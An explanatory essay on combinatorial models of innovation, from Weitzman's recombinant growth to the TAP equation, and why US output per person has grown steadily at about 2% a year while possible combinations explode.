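# Why innovation grows steadily while its possible combinations explode

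## Explosive models and a steady record

Combinatorial innovation is the view that people make new inventions largely by combining old ones. The economist Martin Weitzman, who built an influential model of the process in 1998, used the light bulb as his example. As the economist Matt Clancy retells it in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Thomas Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before he found a filament that worked. The bulb then became a component of desk lamps, spotlights and headlights. An *ingredient* is an existing invention or idea that can be combined with others to make something new. A *combination* is a set of two or more ingredients that might make a new invention, whether or not anyone has tried it.

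Each successful combination adds an ingredient, and each new ingredient opens up more combinations than the one before it, so simple models of innovation predict growth that accelerates to absurd levels. Yet output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for a century and a half. Either the models are wrong or something slows the process. The main possible causes are that nearly all combinations are useless, that testing them takes money and time, that good ideas get rarer as people find the easy ones, that old inventions drop out of use, and that the number of researchers is limited.

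### Why combinations outrun ingredients

N ingredients can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, since each can pair with N − 1 others and multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice. Ten ingredients make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. The count is far larger if a combination can have any number of parts. Each ingredient is then either in or out, which gives 2^N subsets, or 2^N − N − 1 without the empty set and the N single-member sets. One more ingredient adds N new pairs but doubles the number of subsets. Clancy points out that 266 ingredients give about 10^80 subsets, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and that the US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 subclasses. With one ingredient per subclass, the number of subsets would have over 45,000 digits.

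A theory of growth also needs a rule for how many combinations people try, and a *hit rate* (p), the share of tried combinations that turn out useful. Clancy's example uses about the simplest rule possible, which is that people try every pair once. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are viable. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas, rounding down. In the next period there are 149 ideas and 11,026 pairs, but people have already tried 4,950 of those, which leaves 6,076. Repeating the calculation for later periods gives the following.

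| Period | Ideas at the start | Pairs not yet tried | New ideas | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,696% |

(Clancy's text rounds the second harvest up to 61 and so has 210 ideas where the table has 209. His later figures of 1.6 million and 153 million untried pairs agree with rounding down throughout.)

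The percentage growth rate keeps rising from period 2 onwards. Clancy describes growth up to period 5 as roughly exponential, and it may look that way on a graph, but exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In period 6, the new ideas outnumber all the earlier ones by 87 to one, and another round would add about 12 billion.

The example is sensitive to its starting values. With a hit rate of 0.4%, the same 100 ideas yield 19 new ones, then 8, then 3, then 1, then none. Each pair has only one trial, so the first round must produce enough new ideas to keep supplying fresh pairs. For 100 ideas, the threshold is a hit rate of about 0.5%. For 1,000 ideas it is about 0.05%, so a large stock of ideas can keep growing at a hit rate too low to sustain a small one.

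### Growth that reaches infinity at a date

A smoother version is easier to solve. Let people try any pair again at any time, and let the number of ingredients grow in proportion to the number of pairs:

dN/dt = pN²

Here p takes in the hit rate, the pace at which people try pairs, and the factor of one half. Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives 1/N(0) − 1/N(t) = pt, and therefore

N(t) = N(0) / (1 − pN(0)t)

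As t approaches 1/(pN(0)), the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. Growth to infinity in a finite time is called *finite-time blow-up*.

Exponential growth, dN/dt = gN, has the solution N(0)e^(gt), which grows without limit but is finite at every date. Its percentage growth rate is a constant g, whereas the rate in the pairwise process is pN, so every new invention raises it. If both processes start at 2% a year, exponential growth doubles N every 35 years. Pairwise growth doubles it in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25, and N becomes infinite in year 50, by which time exponential growth has multiplied it by 2.7.

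Pairs are the mild case. The *TAP equation* takes its name from the "theory of the adjacent possible", the idea that what can come next depends on what already exists, and it allows combinations of any size. In the form that Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study, it reads

N(t+1) = (1 − μ)N(t) + Σ αᵢ C(N(t), i), with i running from 2 to N(t)

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i ingredients out of N, αᵢ is the share of those combinations that yield a new item, and μ is the fraction of old items that disappear at each step. Without damping (every αᵢ = 1 and μ = 0), the sum is 2^N − N − 1, and each new total is 2 to the power of the old one, minus 1. Two items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. The next total has over 10^37 digits.

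Part of this growth is double counting, since the equation creates the same combinations again at every step. Cortês and colleagues also ran a version without the duplicates, and it still grows explosively, from 2 to 3, 6, 59 and then 6 × 10^17.

The continuous version of the TAP equation reaches infinity in a finite time, but the original never does, because each step adds a finite number of items. In the continuous version, each new ingredient at least doubles the number of combinations, so each wait for the next ingredient is at most half as long as the one before. The total wait is therefore at most twice the first, however many ingredients arrive. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, take this difference as a reason to distrust any predicted date for a singularity, since real systems are finite and move in steps. They are right about the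 date, but whether a model gives infinity or 10^38 matters little for the puzzle about growth.

### The record

Growth economists commonly use the United States to represent the frontier, meaning the richest countries of the day. Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts US output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. Growth averaged 2.03% a year between 1870 and 2007. The rate varied within that period, averaging 1.76% up to 1929, 2.50% between 1950 and 1973, and 1.82% from 1973 to 1995. Output per person fell by nearly 20% in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its old peak. These figures look nothing like the last column of Clancy's table. If output per person had followed the pairwise equation from 1870, with growth starting at 1.76% a year, it would have become infinite in 1927.

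Recent growth has also been steady. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026) shows that output per person in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8% higher than a year earlier. In the previous four quarters, the year-over-year increases were 2.1%, 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.9%. A later release from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), reports that total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. But that rate annualizes a single quarter's growth and includes population growth, and one quarter is too little evidence to establish a new trend.

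The steadiness is strange given what people invented in those years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts the US growth rate at roughly 2% for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the published version of the essay, in which Jones lists electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet, and notes that many such technologies also made research more productive. None of them changed the long-run growth rate. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) suggests that growth may have needed a great new technology every few decades to stay at 2%.

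Growth has been steady only in the modern period. Jones's 2016 survey also includes figures for Western Europe and the United States combined over two thousand years, and in these the growth rate itself rises.

| Year | Output per person (1990 dollars) | Yearly growth since the row above | Yearly population growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | – | – |
| 1000 | 420 | −0.03% | 0.01% |
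| 1500 | 780 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,240 | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| 1900 | 3,350 | 1.24% | 1.01% |
| 2006 | 26,200 | 1.94% | 0.76% |

World population growth accelerated for even longer. In the economist Michael Kremer's data, which Jones cites, population grew by 0.00035% a year between one million BCE and 10,000 BCE. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, gives 0.2% a year for 1500 to 1800, 0.6% for the nineteenth century, 0.9% for 1900 to 1950 and 1.9% for the following quarter-century.

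A series like this reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with a best-fitting k of about 1, which makes it the pairwise equation. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The day has passed, and the forecast will be wrong even allowing for that margin, because world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman (2020) returned to the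 question in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to the value of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, output becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. The model fits the whole span very well but later periods less well. Nineteenth-century output exceeded what earlier data implied, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

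It is uncertain how far back the pairwise pattern goes. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that population grew exponentially at first, at about 0.03% a year, then faster than exponentially, and took the pairwise form only from about 1700. A good fit also does not show that combination was the cause. Bellina and colleagues get the population curve by treating reproduction as an interaction between pairs, but doubling a population roughly doubles the number of couples rather than quadrupling it. Other mechanisms produce the same curve, including one in which more people have more ideas and better ideas feed more people.

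*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) presents two facts that need explaining. Output per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while world output accelerated over 10,000 years. A theory in which growth is always steady would fit the modern period but not the history before it.

### Combinations, inventions and productivity

Clancy's table counts ideas and the US record measures output, so inferring one from the other requires an argument. Three quantities are involved, and they need not grow in the same way.

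The formulas N(N − 1)/2 and 2^N count possible combinations. These can explode without affecting the economy, since nobody has to try them. *Realized innovation* is the stock of inventions that people have made and found useful. Patents are a common stand-in for it, and US patents have grown exponentially, with no sign of blow-up. Productivity is how much people can produce with what they know, and *frontier productivity* (Z) is the productivity of the best idea anyone has found so far. Clancy uses the candle and the light bulb to distinguish realized innovation from frontier productivity. Both are useful inventions, but the bulb was valuable mainly because it gave better light than a candle, not because people now had two sources of light.

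The puzzle depends on how inventions affect productivity. If each invention raises productivity by 2%, one invention a year is enough for 2% exponential growth, even though the number of inventions grows only linearly. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount, productivity grows exponentially only if the number of inventions does. And if only the best idea for each task matters, a million new ideas that are worse than the best add nothing.

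Output per person is a rough measure of productivity, because it also rises when people have more schooling or when more of them have jobs. Jones attributes 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly US growth since the 1950s to total factor productivity, the part that capital and labour don't explain. Total factor productivity has grown less steadily than output per person. In private business, it grew by 1.1% a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6% a year from 2003 to 2022.

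### Two questions for every explanation

It matters whether any proposed limit on explosive growth prevents blow-up or only delays it, and whether it produces exponential growth over a range of parameter values or only at one exact value.

Von Foerster's equation, dN/dt = aN^(1+k), makes the second question concrete. If k is above zero, N reaches infinity in a finite time, and if k is below zero, N keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero. Only k = 0 gives exponential growth. A theory that prevents the explosion by lowering k therefore has to lower it to exactly zero and explain why it stops there. Cortês and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they let old items disappear from the TAP equation. At one critical rate of loss the total stays constant, but it dies out if the rate is slightly higher and explodes if the rate is slightly lower.

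Over a limited period, k need not be exactly zero for growth to look steady. If growth starts at 2% a year, after 150 years the rate will have risen to 2.9% with k = 0.1, or fallen to 1.5% with k = −0.1. The US growth rate has varied by about as much between sub-periods, so these cases are hard to distinguish from k = 0 in the record. The record does rule out values near k = 1, which would have led to a blow-up after about 50 years. With k = 0.1, the blow-up would come after 500 years.

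For the same reason, a long run of exponential growth does not prove that anything has prevented an explosion. In one variant of the TAP equation, Cortês and colleagues let new items also arise from a single predecessor, as when a maker improves last year's model. They set the rate of these improvements at 1% per step and gave true combinations a success rate of one in a million. The total grew exponentially for about 200 steps, then exploded with essentially no warning.

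## Low hit rates: most combinations are useless

In 1993 the economist Paul Romer pointed out that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. Jones (2022) recounts in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that when Romer presented such calculations at an early seminar, his colleague George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". If so, a formula such as 2^N counts mostly useless combinations, and the useful ones might be few enough to give only ordinary growth.

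Useful combinations are probably rare. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who helped develop the TAP equation, pictured possible designs as points on a landscape, with height representing how well each one works. If the parts of a design work independently, the landscape has a single peak, and an inventor can climb it by improving one part at a time. If each part affects how the others work, the landscape is rugged. In the extreme case, changing one part produces a design whose quality is unrelated to the old one's. With 20 parts that each come in two versions, there are about a million designs, and each has 20 neighbours that differ from it in one part. One design in 21 is better than all its neighbours, so there are about 50,000 local peaks, and nearly all of them are far below the highest. When parts interact this way, two that each work well in their own setting may be useless together.

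Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, found that experiments with new components and new combinations lead to inventions that are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness. An unfamiliar combination can therefore be worth more than the average suggests, and a few successes may make up for many failures.

The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Henri Poincaré* reprints the chapter in which Poincaré made Akerlof's point about mathematics. He wrote that anyone can form new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that the combinations are endless and most are of no interest. The most fruitful ones often join distant fields, though most combinations of distant fields are fruitless too. He also noticed that he never had to look at the fruitless ones, and compared the inventor to an examiner who meets only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination.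 He guessed that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations and that a sense of mathematical beauty lets only the harmonious ones reach consciousness.

Poincaré's account supports Akerlof on how rare good combinations are, but it weakens the case that rarity slows innovation. If an inventor can dismiss chicken ice cream without making any, a billion such recipes need not slow innovation. In Jones's model they do no harm, because people use only the best recipe they have found. But Poincaré wrote that the number of possible combinations "would frighten the imagination", and he doubted that even the unconscious mind could form them all. He suggested that people first pick out the elements worth combining through deliberate work.

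### A constant hit rate only delays the explosion

In the pairwise equation, dN/dt = pN², the number of ingredients N reaches infinity at time 1/(pN(0)). Lowering the hit rate p by a factor of a hundred only stretches the curve along the time axis, so N still reaches infinity, but takes a hundred times longer.

The TAP equation, which allows combinations of any size, behaves similarly. Cortês and colleagues started it with two items, let none disappear, and counted the steps until the total passed ten billion. It took 5 steps with a hit rate of 1, 85 with 0.01, and 7,800 with 0.0001. The starting number of items matters far more than the hit rate. With ten items instead of two, a hit rate of 0.0001 took only 20 steps, because two items form one combination and ten form 1,013.

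In Bellina and colleagues' solution of the continuous version, the wait before blow-up is proportional to 1/(α2^N), where α is the hit rate and N is the starting number of ingredients. Halving the hit rate therefore doubles the wait, and adding one starting ingredient brings it back to its original length. Twenty extra ingredients are enough to offset a hit rate a million times lower.

These equations treat growth as certain and smooth, whereas real discoveries come at unpredictable times. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analyzed a version that includes chance. Every set of existing items has a small probability of producing a new item in each short interval, and larger sets have lower probabilities. They proved that if no items disappear, the total reaches infinity in a finite time with probability 1. Their worked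 example starts with ten items. A single item produces a new one at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, and the rate is divided by 100 for each item added to the set. The expected time to infinity is about 242 units, with a standard deviation of 12. By their formula, it takes about 195 of those units to reach the first hundred items and the remaining 47 to go from a hundred to infinity.

The result doesn't depend on large combinations. If only pairs can succeed, each at rate p, the expected wait for the next item is 2/(pn(n − 1)) when there are n items. Adding up these waits from the starting stock N(0) onwards gives 2/(p(N(0) − 1)), which is finite for any hit rate above zero. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) spreads the process over space. Innovation in its model travels in waves and can die out locally, but growth is still explosive, as in the original model.

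Some proponents of the combinatorial view regard this pattern as a success. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argued that people had been combining and modifying goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this process was bound to produce a very long period of slow change and then a sudden takeoff. A low hit rate is a reasonable explanation of why the takeoff came so late, but it doesn't explain why growth in the richest countries has stayed at about 2% a year since then, because in these models growth keeps accelerating after the takeoff.

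### When each pair has only one trial

In all these models, people can try the same combination repeatedly. That is sometimes realistic, since a pair that fails today may work once materials or tools improve. But if each pair can be tried only once, as in Clancy's example, a low hit rate can stop growth.

The threshold is easy to derive. Let N₀ be the starting number of ideas and Nₜ the number after t rounds. In each round people try every pair they have not tried before. By the end of round t + 1 they have therefore tried every pair among the Nₜ ideas exactly once, and a share p of those trials has succeeded. Ignoring rounding, the total is the original stock plus all the successes:

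Nₜ₊₁ = N₀ + pNₜ(Nₜ − 1)/2 ≈ N₀ + pNₜ²/2

Growth stops if N reaches a value that this formula leaves unchanged, so that N = N₀ + pN²/2. Solving the quadratic gives

N = (1 ± √(1 − 2pN₀)) / p

The stock of ideas levels off only if the starting stock, N₀, is no larger than 1/(2p), where p is the hit rate. At a hit rate of 1%, this threshold is about 50 ideas. A society that starts with 40 ideas stalls at about 55, while one that starts with 60 explodes. When a new idea joins 100 others, it can form 100 new pairs, which at 1% yield one further idea on average. With fewer than 100 others, it yields less than one, and growth tends to die out, as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. A society can start with fewer than 100 ideas and still explode if the early rounds add enough to bring the stock past 100.

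Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, in *The phase transition in random catalytic sets*, found the same kind of jump in a model meant to cover chemicals, goods and ideas, with a cap on the number of possible products. If the rules for making products are dense enough, a small increase in the starting stock raises the final number of products from a handful to nearly all that are possible. *Studies in the physics of evolution* (2007) later extended the result to more general systems, which also need a critical level of initial diversity before their diversity jumps.

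The one-trial rule is the only case so far in which a constant hit rate prevents an explosion, but it does so by ending growth. It also works only in a closed system. If people occasionally discover a new material or an idea that doesn't build on earlier ones, the starting stock effectively rises, and a stalled society gradually moves towards the threshold.

Just above the threshold, growth can look steady for a while. With 60 starting ideas and a 1% hit rate, the growth rate falls from 30% in the first round to 11% in the third, and stays between 9% and 11% through the seventh. By the twelfth round it is 96%, which rounds 3 to 7 alone would give little reason to expect.

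### How fast the hit rate must fall

If a constant hit rate won't do, perhaps the hit rate has fallen as the number of ingredients has grown. Exponential growth means that new ideas arrive in proportion to N. Setting pN² equal to gN, where g is the growth rate, gives

p = g/N

so the hit rate must halve every time the number of ingredients doubles. For larger combinations it must fall faster. If people combine three ingredients at a time, the number of combinations grows roughly as N³, and p must fall as 1/N². If they can use any subset, p must fall roughly as N/2^N, which means that it almost halves with every single new ingredient. Going from 100 ingredients to 200 would require the hit rate for pairs to halve, but the hit rate for subsets would have to fall by a factor of about 6 × 10^29.

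If the hit rate p falls slightly too slowly or too fast, the result is a different kind of growth. If p falls as 1/N^b for pairs, the growth equation is von Foerster's with k = 1 − b. Only b = 1 gives exponential growth, though a b of 0.9 or 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from it in the US record. Growth is much more sensitive to the hit rate for subsets. If each new ingredient cuts the hit rate by 49%, successes per period still grow by 2% with every ingredient and the process explodes. If the cut is 51%, successes dwindle and N eventually grows only as the logarithm of time.

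### What could make it fall

Incompatibility between fields is the most promising cause. Suppose that each ingredient combines usefully only with others in its own field, and that a field contains about a hundred ingredients. About 50N of the N²/2 possible pairs are then workable, so the workable share is 100/N, which falls just fast enough to keep the number of workable pairs proportional to N. The same holds for larger combinations, because a field of fixed size contains a fixed number of them, and the total grows only with the number of fields. This gives exponential growth without a finely tuned exponent.

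This explanation assumes that fields don't grow, so new ingredients must open up new fields rather than join old ones. If there are always 1,000 fields and each of them expands, the workable share of pairs stays at about 1 in 1,000, and the number of workable pairs still explodes, only later. It is hard to see why an ingredient's number of workable partners should stay fixed as the number of ingredients grows. People have used electric motors and transistors in almost every industry, including industries that arose after these inventions.

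The barrier between fields must also be complete, or very nearly so, to keep growth steady. Suppose an economy has 100,000 ingredients, combinations within fields produce growth of 2% a year, and each pair from different fields has a one in 100 million chance each year of yielding something useful. Growth then starts at 2.05% and reaches only 2.4% after a century, but it passes 4% in year 151, and the number of ingredients becomes infinite in year 186. Poincaré thought that the rare successes across distant fields were the most fruitful of all. If so, they would matter even sooner.

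Large combinations may also be less likely to work. Cortês and colleagues tested this by dividing the success rate by a constant factor for each additional part. Starting from two items, blow-up took 18 steps with a factor of 10, 144 with a factor of 100 and 1,392 with a factor of 1,000. This again only delays the explosion, because the number of successes still grows exponentially with the number of ingredients. With a factor of 1,000, it eventually grows by 0.1% with each new ingredient instead of doubling, so it takes about 700 new ingredients to double. Even excluding all combinations of more than two parts leaves the pairwise equation, which also blows up.

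Difficulty can prevent an explosion only if it rises as the stock of ideas grows, not just with the number of parts in a combination. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Clancy suggests this might happen because modern ideas are large hierarchies of earlier ideas, which may be harder to combine. Suppose the stock doubles with each generation of inventions. If each generation is half as likely as the last to combine well, the hit rate falls as 1/N and growth is exponential. If each is only 40% less likely, the hit rate falls as about 1/N^0.74 and growth accelerates to a blow-up. The hierarchy argument doesn't explain why the figure should be a half.

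Explaining steady growth by a falling hit rate risks being circular. If the number of inventions, N, grows at a steady 2%, then new inventions as a share of possible pairs must fall as 1/N, whatever the cause. The share would fall in the same way if the hit rate never changed and people tried a smaller and smaller fraction of the possible pairs. Saying that growth is steady because the hit rate falls as 1/N therefore restates the record, unless someone can measure the hit rate without using the growth rate. Some models do this openly. Jones notes that the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl prevent explosive growth by assuming that extra combinations eventually add almost nothing to the number of new ideas.

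Independent evidence is thin. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that US patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections between technologies since the 1950s, as we would expect if promising new connections were running out. But patents record successes and leave out most failures, so the decline could also mean that inventors were attempting fewer new connections, and neither explanation gives a figure for b.

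### Steady growth from improvement

Low hit rates could explain steady growth in another way, if combination has not been the main source of growth so far. This is the case in the two-scale TAP model, the variant in which Cortês and colleagues let single items give rise to improved ones:

N(t+1) = N(t) + α₁N(t) + α(2^N(t) − N(t) − 1)

Here α₁ is the rate of these improvements, and α is the much lower hit rate for combinations. The full model also has a rate of loss, which reduces α₁. Improvement alone gives exponential growth, since twice as many items produce twice as many improvements. With α₁ at 1% and α at one in a million, the two sources compare as follows.

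| Items | New items per step from improvement | New items per step from combination | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.0% |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.016 | 1.1% |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| 24 | 0.24 | 16.8 | 71% |

Combination catches up with improvement at about 17 items, which the model reaches at around step 210. Until shortly before then, combination adds too little for anyone to see the jump coming, and then the growth rate rises from under 2% to over 70% in about ten steps. Lowering the hit rate from one in a million to one in a trillion moves the crossover to about 38 items, but improvement alone would reach that number only about 80 steps later.

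Growth accelerates without warning only if combinations can have any number of parts. In the example of the separate fields, where the rare successes were all pairs, growth took decades to rise from 2% to 4%, so an observer would have had time to notice. In the two-scale model, steady growth comes almost entirely from improvement and lasts only while combination produces too little to matter.

That is hard to reconcile with patent data. Jones cites Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to over 75% in recent decades. Many of those combinations may be minor, and a patent that joins two technologies for the first time may still be mainly an improvement to one of them. But if combination already accounts for most inventions, the two-scale model implies that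 growth should be accelerating by now.

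## The cost of testing: Weitzman's limit

The share of possible combinations that succeed can fall even if the combinations are as good as ever, because people may lack the resources to try most of them. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that crosses plant varieties to breed better ones. A station with a thousand varieties has about half a million possible crosses, but not enough fields to grow them all. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, more than their capacity to come up with them.

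### Paying for each combination

Weitzman's model runs in periods. In each period people consider only the new pairs, meaning those that include an ingredient added in the period before. Weitzman calls these pairs hybrids. If there are N ingredients now and there were M a period ago, the number of hybrids is

H = N(N − 1)/2 − M(M − 1)/2

With 149 ingredients now and 100 before, H is 6,076, as in Clancy's table. Clancy gave every pair the same 1% chance of success, whereas in Weitzman's model the chance depends on money. Society spends a fixed share s of its output Y on research and divides the money equally among the hybrids, so each gets sY/H. If π(x) is the chance that a hybrid succeeds when people spend x on it, then

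new ingredients = H × π(sY/H)

*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) lists Weitzman's conditions on π. It is zero when spending is zero, rises with spending, and can't exceed 1. Each extra dollar adds no more to π than the one before.

### Why the number of hybrids stops mattering

The number of hybrids grows much faster than output, so spending per hybrid tends to zero. Close to zero, a smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so π(x) is approximately π′(0)x. Here π′(0) is the slope of the curve at zero, or the chance of success that the first dollar buys. Therefore

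new ingredients ≈ H × π′(0) × sY/H = π′(0)sY

and H cancels out. If there are twice as many hybrids, each gets half the money and has half the chance, so the number of successes stays the same. It now depends only on the total budget, and each success costs 1/π′(0).

Suppose the chance of success is 1% × x/(x + 1), where x is the amount spent in millions of dollars. A million dollars buys a 0.5% chance, and no amount of money buys more than 1%. Each row in the table below has a hundred times as many hybrids as the previous row, but only twice the budget.

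| Hybrids | Research budget | Spending per hybrid | Chance of success | New ideas | Cost per new idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 billion | $1,000,000 | 0.5% | 50 | $200 million |
| 1 million | $20 billion | $20,000 | 0.02% | 196 | $102 million |
| 100 million | $40 billion | $400 | 0.0004% | 400 | $100 million |
| 10 billion | $80 billion | $8 | 0.000008% | 800 | $100 million |

New ideas almost quadruple in the first step because the extra hybrids let people spread out a budget that was yielding diminishing returns. After that, new ideas double each time the budget doubles.

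Nobody can test much for $8, so in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* Clancy more realistically gives each test a fixed price, $1 million, and lets people leave most hybrids untested. US output was $21 trillion in 2020, enough to pay for 21 million tests. That would cover every untried pair in his table up to period 5, when testing all 1.57 million pairs would take about 7.5% of output. Period 6 has 153 million pairs, and most must go untested. A country that spent 3% of its output on research would become unable to test every pair one period earlier. If 1% of tests succeed, each success costs $100 million, as in the last rows of the table above.

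Edison's search for a filament shows the limit in a single laboratory. Each candidate material, joined to the rest of the bulb, was a hybrid. To test one, his staff had to shape it into a filament, seal it in glass, pump out the air and run a current through it. Works in Progress' *Thomas Edison tinkerer* describes painstaking experiments before a carbon filament kept glowing in 1879. Having ten thousand more plant fibres would not have let his staff test any more of them in a week, while a second laboratory would have roughly doubled the number. Better guesses about which materials to try would also have helped, because they would have needed fewer tests for each success, but a single improvement of that kind raises the pace of invention without making it accelerate forever.

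Weitzman's model also explains why the hit rate falls, which the previous section only assumed. Each new ingredient creates about N hybrids, but in the long run only about one of them succeeds. The share that succeeds therefore falls as 1/N, even though the hybrids don't get worse.

### The growth rate

If research receives a fixed share of output, and output rises in proportion to what people have invented and built, growth is exponential. Clancy compares this to an animal population with unlimited food, in which each animal has a fixed number of offspring. Similarly, the income from each technology pays for a fixed number of new ones.

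In the full model, output depends on capital K, meaning machines and buildings, and on the number of workers L multiplied by the stock of ideas:

Y = F(K, NL)

The number of workers is constant, and doubling both K and N doubles output. People invest a share s_K of output in capital and a share s in research, so capital grows by s_K·Y a year and ideas by sπ′(0)Y. If both grow at the same rate g, then K = s_K·Y/g and N = sπ′(0)Y/g. Putting these into the production function and cancelling Y gives

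g = F(s_K, sπ′(0)L)

Tsur and Zemel give this as Weitzman's long-run growth rate. It is constant and does not depend on the number of hybrids. The result would be the same if people combined three ingredients at a time, or any number, because it only requires the supply of hybrids to outgrow the budget. With a falling hit rate, by contrast, it made an enormous difference whether people combined pairs or subsets.

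The model can also account for the acceleration before modern times. When ingredients are few, hybrids are scarce and each success is expensive. In Tsur and Zemel's continuous-time version, with the success curve from the table, a new idea costs $100 million × N/(N − 100), where N is the number of ingredients. That is $200 million with 200 ingredients and $101 million with 10,000. If output is proportional to ideas and the long-run growth rate is 2%, growth takes about 150 years to rise from 0.15% to 1.24%, and about another 150 to reach 1.94%. These are the average rates for Western Europe and the United States in 1500–1820, 1820–1900 and 1900–2006. The midpoints of those periods are 200 and then 93 years apart, so the model gets the total time about right but not the length of each stage. It does worse for the Middle Ages, where it puts growth at practically zero, whereas the estimate for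 1000 to 1500 is 0.12% a year.

The model's prediction that growth is permanently faster in a larger economy also fits badly. The model predicts this because a larger population has more output to spend on research, while an idea costs the same however many people use it. Population in Western Europe and the United States more than doubled between 1900 and 2006. If capital earns a third of income, the formula implies that this raised the growth rate by about 70%, but US growth shows no such rise.

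### What the result assumes

Weitzman's limit stops the explosion only if π′(0), the slope of the success curve at zero spending, is finite. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth and Intellectual Property Rights* (Marchese, Marsiglio and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. If the chance of success instead rises with the square root of spending, the slope at zero is infinite. H hybrids sharing a total budget R then yield successes in proportion to H × √(R/H), or √(HR), so adding hybrids always increases successes. Each new ingredient creates about N hybrids, so H is about N times the number of new ingredients. Substituting this for H and solving shows that the number of new ingredients is proportional to NR. If the budget is also proportional to N, growth again follows the explosive pairwise equation.

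The square-root case is hard to believe because a one-cent test would yield 10,000 times as many successes per dollar as a million-dollar one. Real tests have some minimum cost, so Weitzman's assumption seems reasonable. His limit on explosive growth requires only this assumption, which makes it a strong result.

Steady growth also requires that doubling capital and ideas together exactly doubles output. Leaving capital aside, suppose that output is proportional to N^φ. New ideas then also arrive at a rate proportional to N^φ, which is von Foerster's equation with k = φ − 1, so growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. If each idea raised output by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, output would follow the pairwise equation and reach infinity in a finite time, even if the cost of each test stayed the same. So the cost of testing prevents an explosion in the number of ideas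 only if the value of ideas doesn't grow too fast.

The cost per success must also stay constant. Suppose output is proportional to ideas, growth starts at 2% a year, and the research share is fixed. Different trends in cost then have the following effects.

| Cost per success | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| Constant | Stays at 2% |
| Rises 1% a year | Halves every 70 years, and N levels off at 7.4 times its starting value |
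| Falls 1% a year | Doubles every 70 years, without reaching infinity at any date |
| Rises 7% with each doubling of N | Falls to about 1.5% after 150 years and eventually towards zero |
| Falls 7% with each doubling of N | Rises to about 2.9% after 150 years and reaches infinity after about 500 |

In the last row, cheaper tests bring new ideas, which make tests cheaper still. The third row lacks this feedback because the cost falls at a set pace over time. As Clancy reports, growth in Weitzman's model can halt if combining ideas gets harder, reach a singularity if it gets easier, or remain steady in between.

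We have no strong reason to expect the cost of a test to stay constant. Weitzman measures it in units of output, which suits tests that mainly use materials and equipment. If a test takes a fixed amount of a researcher's time, its cost rises with wages, and steady growth requires a growing number of researchers.

### Choosing the research budget

Weitzman takes the shares of output that go to saving and to research as given. Tsur and Zemel instead have society choose the shares that give people the most satisfaction over time. In their model, a government taxes households to pay for research and makes the results available to everyone.

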